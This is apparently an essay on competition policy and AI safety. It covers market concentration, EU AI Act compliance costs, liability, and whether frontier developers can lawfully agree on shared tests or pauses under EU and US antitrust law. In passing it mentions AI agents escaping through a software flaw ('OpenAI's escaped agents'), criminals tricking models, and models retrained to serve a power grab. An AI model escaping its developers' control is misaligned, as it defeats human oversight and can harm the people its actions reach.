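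All of these dangers grow if one developer is far ahead or supplies every part of the state. With several developers, an army can check one company's system with another's, and a group that tries to seize power will face opponents with comparable tools. Having more developers also gives more people the chance to attempt this, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to be loyal to its owner. But a plot that would succeed against people without strong AI might well fail against people who have it, so having several developers probably lowers the risk overall.

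Böhm worried about private power over customers. Davidson and his co-authors extend that concern to subordinates, whose power to refuse orders has protected constitutions more often than any competition law has. Competition, Böhm's remedy, only partly solves their problem, because competing for customers doesn't prevent a developer from secretly using its best model itself. To prevent that, a state needs rules on internal use and outside inspection.

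Limiting frontier AI to a few developers under close state supervision would put control of the strongest AI, its oversight and the means of force in the hands of a small group. This is probably the safest arrangement against accidents and criminals if the group's members are trustworthy, but if they are not, there may be nobody outside the group strong enough to stop them. The founders of the Freiburg School, who had watched the Weimar Republic collapse, would not have accepted that risk.

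### Safety rules as barriers to entry

Safety rules can also concentrate a market. Fudenberg and Koh note that when several AI chiefs called for a slower pace in September 2026, critics objected that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

To limit this effect, the EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on the most capable models. Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to document it, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release their weights under a free licence are exempt from most of the documentation, but only below the threshold for systemic risk, 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training. Above it, every provider must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from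 theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Training a model at the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations costs roughly $17 million in computing. An H100 chip performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that, so the run takes about 7 million chip-hours at $2.50 each. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million, they add 29 per cent to the cost of this run but 0.1 per cent to the cost of a $4 billion run. Computing also becomes cheaper every year, so a threshold that once covered only the largest firms gradually covers smaller ones.

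Published estimates of compliance costs mostly concern applications that the Act treats as high-risk, such as recruitment software. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, which together come to 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. A study ordered by the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would also need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That sum is trivial for Microsoft but could pay several engineers at a start-up.

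Evidence from privacy law suggests that such costs concentrate markets. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers and the market for these suppliers became 17 per cent more concentrated. Google gained relative to its smaller competitors, partly because websites under legal pressure kept the supplier they knew.

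Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, and an ordoliberal would agree up to a point. But a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large firm's, particularly if it was trained on answers from the large firm's model. A better way is to give every firm the same duty and change how firms pay for it. A public institute could test every model above the threshold and charge each developer the same percentage of its sales. At 0.1 per cent, a developer with $50 billion in sales would pay $50 million, and one with $100 million would pay $100,000. This would also reduce reliance on the firms' own tests, though a large developer would complain that it was paying to inspect its competitors.

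### Can liability do the work?

Eucken's principles on liability and external harms give ordoliberals a way to deal with unsafe products that doesn't depend on the number of firms. A developer that expects to pay for accidents should test properly, however many rivals it has.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive puts part of this into law for products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one seems likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker also remains responsible for its updates, which suits AI models that change after release.

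The directive does less against the harms that worry the safety camp. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient injured by the delay could sue the developer, but would have to persuade a court that a model is defective if criminals can trick it. The hospital could not claim its own costs, because the directive compensates only people, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. If the criminals ran downloaded weights on their own machines, the model might never be identified. Free software supplied outside a business is exempt. A separate AI liability directive would have made it easier to sue careless providers, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies the general problem that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

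Some harms are also too large for any firm to pay for. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a model with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year. The firm can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $5 million, and it has no financial reason to buy a $10 million safeguard. A firm worth $1 trillion would bear the full expected loss of $500 million, so it would buy the safeguard.

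Breaking up a large developer weakens the threat of liability against each of the smaller firms that result, which is awkward for ordoliberals. Eucken's proposal to make majority shareholders liable would help where a rich parent company owns the laboratory, but it would not apply to minority investors, such as Amazon in Anthropic. Even unlimited liability does not guarantee payment. Japanese law made the power company TEPCO liable without limit for the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, but TEPCO could not pay, and the state took control of it the next year.

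Lawmakers could require developers to insure each other. American nuclear operators must each buy private cover, and after a large accident they all pay into a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. A similar fund would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety, but they would all share the cost of a reckless newcomer's accident, and incumbents might use that as an excuse to keep newcomers out. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. OpenAI's escaped agents are the sort of case he has in mind, since a court could make the company pay for the harm the agents could have caused as well as the harm they did cause.

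Even perfect liability among developers would not end the race. When Gan assumes that each laboratory counts the full risk its speed creates for the industry, but keeps the prize for arriving first, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent. Removing only the prize lowers it to 12 per cent. From a starting risk of 25 per cent, however, counting the full risk slows the laboratories slightly more than removing the prize does, so neither can replace the other. The laboratories in Gan's model also consider only their own losses.

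For catastrophes, liability comes too late or the responsible firm can't cover the damage, so an ordoliberal has to rely on the principle of external harms. Eucken thought the state should restrict loggers in advance rather than expect them to compensate future generations for the forests they destroyed. Testing requirements and limits on dangerous releases fit that principle, and they don't require the state to choose how many developers there should be.

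### Which remedies conflict with safety

| Measure | Effect on racing | Effect on misuse | Conflict with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier switching | Makes a head start worth less | Customers may leave for a laxer model | Small |
| Interoperability | Little | Gives more programs access to devices and data | Moderate |
| Separating clouds from laboratories | Little, unless laboratories lose funding | None | Small |
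| Splitting up a laboratory | Adds a racer | Adds weights that thieves can steal | Large |
| Open weights well behind the frontier | Little | Small, if defenders have used the lead time | Small to moderate |
| Open weights at the frontier | Reduces the value of a lead | Removes control for good | Large |

Rules that make it easier to switch AI providers deserve more support from AI safety advocates than they get. They add no developers and reduce the reward for being first. But customers can also switch to avoid safeguards. The filter that Anthropic trained after Fable's suspension interrupts harmless coding work more often, and a programmer can move to a competitor that interrupts less. A common minimum standard for safeguards would remove that reason to leave, so customers would switch to get better models rather than laxer ones.

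On interoperability, such as opening phones to rival assistants, competition and safety conflict mostly over details. EU law already lets a platform refuse access that would compromise its security. The remaining difficulty is stopping gatekeepers from using that exception against every competitor.

The effect of a structural remedy on safety depends on which layer it splits. Separating Nvidia's CUDA software from its chips, or a cloud company from its model business, would spread power without adding a laboratory at the frontier. Splitting a laboratory in two would probably make the race worse. Gan cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. A break-up would also give two companies copies of the same dangerous weights.

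On open weights, Gan finds that if every laboratory immediately published all its findings, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the shared frontier. Gan adds that real releases come late and leave much out, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. They reach criminals too, so a state that used openness to end the race would increase misuse. A workable rule would allow open publication below a set level of dangerous ability and delay it above that level until defenders had had access to a comparable closed model for a fixed number of months. Moonshot's results suggest that the level should depend on what a finished model can do in tests, because removing material from its training data guarantees very little.

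## Can rival AI developers cooperate on safety without forming a cartel?

Many proposals for safer AI depend on agreements between competitors. In Gan's model of racing laboratories, for example, a common limit on research cut the risk more than any other change. The founders of the Freiburg School distrusted such agreements above all else, because they had watched cartels take over much of the Weimar economy.

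### From shared warnings to a joint pause

In the mildest form of cooperation, developers warn each other about an incident or a dangerous ability they have found in a model. They can also write common tests so that results from different laboratories are comparable. A stronger step is to agree not to release a model until it meets certain conditions, or to all stop training for a time. The most far-reaching idea is OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it if that project comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

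The Frontier Model Forum is at the mild end of this range. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. It publishes guidance on testing and supports outside research, but it does not decide when a member may release a model. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

### What Article 101 forbids

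Article 101 covers agreements that restrict competition by object or by effect. Agreements to fix prices or divide up customers restrict competition by object, because they are so plainly harmful that officials need not show their effects on the market. For other agreements, officials compare the market with what it would have been without them. The article's examples include agreements to limit production or technical development, and an agreement to pause AI development could fairly be described that way.

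Warnings raise the least concern. Information becomes sensitive when it helps a firm predict what a competitor will do. A developer that reports that an agent escaped through a flaw in widely used software helps its rivals protect themselves. If it adds that it will therefore hold back its next model until June, they also learn how long they can delay their own. The Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that a single meeting can be enough for an infringement. The Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation between competitors, suggest passing sensitive data through a trustee or a small team with no commercial role.

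Shared tests are usually lawful too. Under the Guidelines, a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everybody can use it on fair terms. An agreement on release conditions doesn't meet these requirements, because it only works if its members have to comply.

The Guidelines are more lenient towards sustainability standards, which may bind the firms that adopt them. Firms must be free not to join, and those that do must be free to exceed the standard. The standard must also either cause no significant rise in price or loss of quality, or cover no more than 20 per cent of the market. AI safety is not among the listed aims, although human rights and resilient infrastructure are. Even if it were, a safety standard might still not qualify, because the leading developers together have far more than 20 per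 cent of the market and customers could call a long wait for a better model a loss of quality.

A joint pause is the hardest form of cooperation to defend. In 2008 the Court of Justice considered a plan by Irish beef processors to cut a quarter of their industry's capacity by having the firms that stayed pay the others to leave. The processors argued that the industry was in crisis, but the court held that the plan restricted competition by object whatever their motive, and could be lawful only under an exemption. OpenAI's promise to help a rival would raise a similar problem if OpenAI carried it out, because one competitor would stop competing by arrangement with another. If OpenAI permanently transferred its staff and chips to the rival, merger control might apply instead.

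A well-intentioned standard can still hold back progress. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. All three could clean exhaust better than the law required, and the agreement spared them from competing to do so. The Commission did not object to their common filler neck or their talks on the fluid's quality. An AI safety standard could break competition law in the same way if it set a maximum level of safety as well as a minimum.

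### Public interest and the four conditions

An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful in two ways. The first, which comes from case law, covers rules that pursue a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. In 2002 the Court of Justice accepted a Dutch bar association's ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably think that the ban protected lawyers' independence. The Court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in 2006.

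The EU's Court of Justice doesn't accept every appeal to safety. In Italy, a body made up mainly of industry representatives set minimum costs for road haulage, supposedly to keep the roads safe. The court rejected this in 2014 because rules on drivers' hours and speed protected road users more directly. In December 2023, in a case about football's Super League, it ruled that agreements whose object is to restrict competition cannot qualify for the public-interest exception.

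The second way is an exemption under Article 101(3), which is open to any agreement if the firms prove that it meets four conditions. The agreement must bring a real benefit, such as a better product, and consumers must receive a fair share of that benefit. Every restriction must be indispensable, and the agreement must not eliminate competition.

The closest precedent for a safety standard may be the Commission's 1999 decision to exempt an agreement among washing machine makers. The makers of nearly all the machines sold in Europe had agreed to stop selling the least efficient ones. Buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, and the Commission estimated that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the extra cost.

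### Three developers and one test

Suppose three developers that together make 75 per cent of EU sales agree not to release a model until it passes a shared test of how much it helps attackers break into computer networks. An independent laboratory runs the test, any other developer may use it, and each company can release its model as soon as it passes.

This is clearly an agreement between competitors, and it makes no difference if all three are American. In 1988 the Court of Justice applied the ban to foreign producers who had coordinated their prices for European buyers.

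Officials would then ask whether the agreement restricts competition by object. The three companies' promise to keep products off the market counts against them, but they have agreed on a condition rather than a quantity or a date. Judges also consider an agreement's content, aims and context before condemning it outright. They would probably look at this agreement's effects, though no court has ruled on anything similar.

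The effects depend on what the companies would have done anyway. All three already have to test their models under the AI Act. If the shared test takes a week and replaces one that each company would have run alone, it changes little. If it delays models by two months, it harms customers, and the companies' combined three-quarters share of the market is too large for that harm to count as insignificant.

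The public-interest route is doubtful because, unlike a bar association that regulates a whole profession, these companies would be regulating themselves and could profit from the result. They would therefore probably need an exemption, and the second condition would be the hardest to meet.

Suppose an attack would cost the EU €100 billion, and the test lowers the yearly risk of one from 3 to 1 per cent. The expected saving is €2 billion, or about €4.40 for each of 450 million residents. Suppose also that the two-month delay costs each of the developers' 50 million customers €20, or €1 billion in total. Society gains twice what the customers lose, but the average customer is €15.60 worse off. The Guidelines count benefits to the wider public only if they also compensate the customers in the affected market, so the agreement fails. It would pass with a one-week delay, which would cost each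 customer €2.50.

The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the test reduced the chance of a €10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected saving would be €10 billion, or about €22 per person, and even the two-month delay would pass. Firms have to support such figures with evidence, which is hardest to do for the rare catastrophes that most worry safety advocates.

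The other conditions are easier to meet. Under the Guidelines, firms are unlikely to need an agreement to do what the law already requires of each of them, so this agreement has to go further than the AI Act. It must also solve a problem that no company could solve alone, such as losing customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Competition survives if the three still compete on price and features and other developers hold the remaining 25 per cent.

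| Change in the facts | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Each developer adopts its own policy without contact with the others | No agreement, so Article 101 does not apply |
| A law requires the test and leaves the companies no choice | No infringement |
| The three also fix release dates, or wait for one another | Restriction by object; only an exemption could save it |
| The test measures general ability, not danger | Probably the same |
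| The three companies' engineers score each other's models | They learn secrets and can delay a rival |
| Only members may use the test | Harder to call the restriction indispensable |
| Members may not promise more than the test requires | Repeats the carmakers' mistake |

### The search for a safe harbour

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), an early paper on the problem, examines 14 forms of cooperation between AI companies, from sharing windfall profits to assisting a competitor, and suggests ways to reduce the conflict with competition law. It predates the 2023 Guidelines and the Super League judgment, which narrowed the public-interest route.

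American law is stricter in form. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms. But agreements to fix prices or limit output are normally illegal per se, whatever their justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies these rules to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

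If every developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but so is the likely benefit. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. Felstead considers a middle option more defensible, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. But the notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might see catastrophic AI risks differently, but few company lawyers would want to test this in court, since a defendant who loses pays three times the damage.

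Pressure for legal protection grew in 2026. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for laboratories that share threat information. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support such a bill because legal uncertainty can deter legitimate work on security risks. A 2015 law set a precedent by protecting American companies that shared information about cyber threats.

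On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that he wanted the US government to grant a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed on slowing down and soon added that his company would not wait for a waiver. An OpenAI executive then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

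Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, arguing that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based almost entirely on public statements, with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. The plaintiffs may well lose, because saying that everyone should slow down is not the same as promising to do so. But the complaint also treats the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, which gives companies a reason not to ask whether their cooperation is legal.

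Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a full antitrust exemption, but many would welcome guidance or a letter from the Justice Department reviewing a specific plan. One thought technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants that guidance to explain when a pause would escape the per se rule. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing procedures already leave more room for cooperation than the debate over a waiver suggests.

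EU law leaves more room in principle, since any agreement can qualify for an exemption. But companies have to judge for themselves whether theirs does, because the Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. The Commission can still send an informal guidance letter on a novel question, so Constantin is nearly, but not entirely, right to conclude that Europe has no waiver to give. In July 2025 the Commission sent one letter to port operators who wanted to buy electric equipment together and another to carmakers who wanted to negotiate patent licences together. A plan for a shared AI safety test would be a good candidate for such a letter.

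The politics are less settled. In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). The EU's antitrust chief, however, has argued that competition reduces the risk from AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Safety as a pretext

An ordoliberal would start with how often firms have used safety rules to keep out rivals. In 1980 a proposal would have allowed plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, in the American national fire code. Makers of steel conduit paid 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. Plastic conduit may have had real drawbacks in a fire, but these recruits were in no position to judge them. The Supreme Court later held that antitrust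 law applied to what the steel conduit makers had done.

Critics see the same danger in AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial rivalry can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that the company calling for a slower race is winning it. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral and others accuse American companies of using safety to entrench their dominance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse", and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar reaction from the White House. Karpf's point is the most useful because it does not depend on anybody's motives.

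Developers can sincerely pause training for safety and still profit from the pause. If three developers each spend $1 billion a month on training their next models, a joint six-month pause could save them up to $18 billion while customers keep paying for the current ones. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels often fail because members cheat in secret, and inspections to verify a pause would remove that weakness. Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside laboratories, with the right to publish what they find, would guard against collusion only if the evaluators report to the public and not mainly to the other developers.

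The ordoliberal objection is about who makes the rules. If three companies decide what counts as safe enough to sell, customers, newcomers and governments are subject to private law in Großmann-Doerth's sense, even if the companies choose well.

### A public rule, and its limits

The ordoliberal alternative is a law that sets the release condition for every developer and an independent office that tests whether models meet it. Felstead notes that such a law removes the antitrust problem, because firms that obey it are not conspiring. It also covers developers that would never join a pact, and it can be enforced. An agreement that breaks Article 101 is void, so its members could not sue a partner that released a model early, whereas the Saxon wood-pulp manufacturers could enforce their agreement in court in 1897. Even the plaintiffs in the American lawsuit do not object to companies asking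 the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Europe already has part of such a law. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that in August 2025 the EU put into force much of what Amodei was asking for. But the AI Act does not require developers to pass a public test before release, so an ordoliberal would want to extend it.

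The main objection to relying on legislation is that it is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, whereas three companies could agree on a safety test in weeks. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of lawmakers to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Ordoliberals can answer that governments act quickly when they are alarmed, as the US government did when it suspended Anthropic's Fable. But the suspension was not based on a general rule, and quick legislation might be no better.

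The other difficulty is that a European law cannot stop a laboratory elsewhere from training a dangerous model or publishing its weights. Companies can sign contracts across borders even when their governments will not sign treaties. But so far the companies that have publicly backed a slowdown are American, and a pact without Chinese developers such as Moonshot or DeepSeek would have much the same geographic limits as a law.

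Developers could cooperate under a temporary pact until legislators pass a law. The pact would be public and open to any developer, a competition authority would have to approve it, and it would expire on a fixed date or when a law replaced it. West Germany's 1957 statute similarly let firms apply to form cartels during a slump. The developers might lobby to renew the pact and to block the law meant to replace it. The authority should therefore approve a shared test and the exchange of warnings before it approves a joint pause, which would save the members the most money and harm their customers most.

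Under the Horizontal Guidelines, an agreement also falls outside Article 101 if it only makes firms comply with precise requirements in a binding international treaty, even if some of the countries that signed the treaty fail to enforce it. If a treaty set such requirements for frontier AI, developers could cooperate across borders under rules written by governments, but no treaty does so yet.
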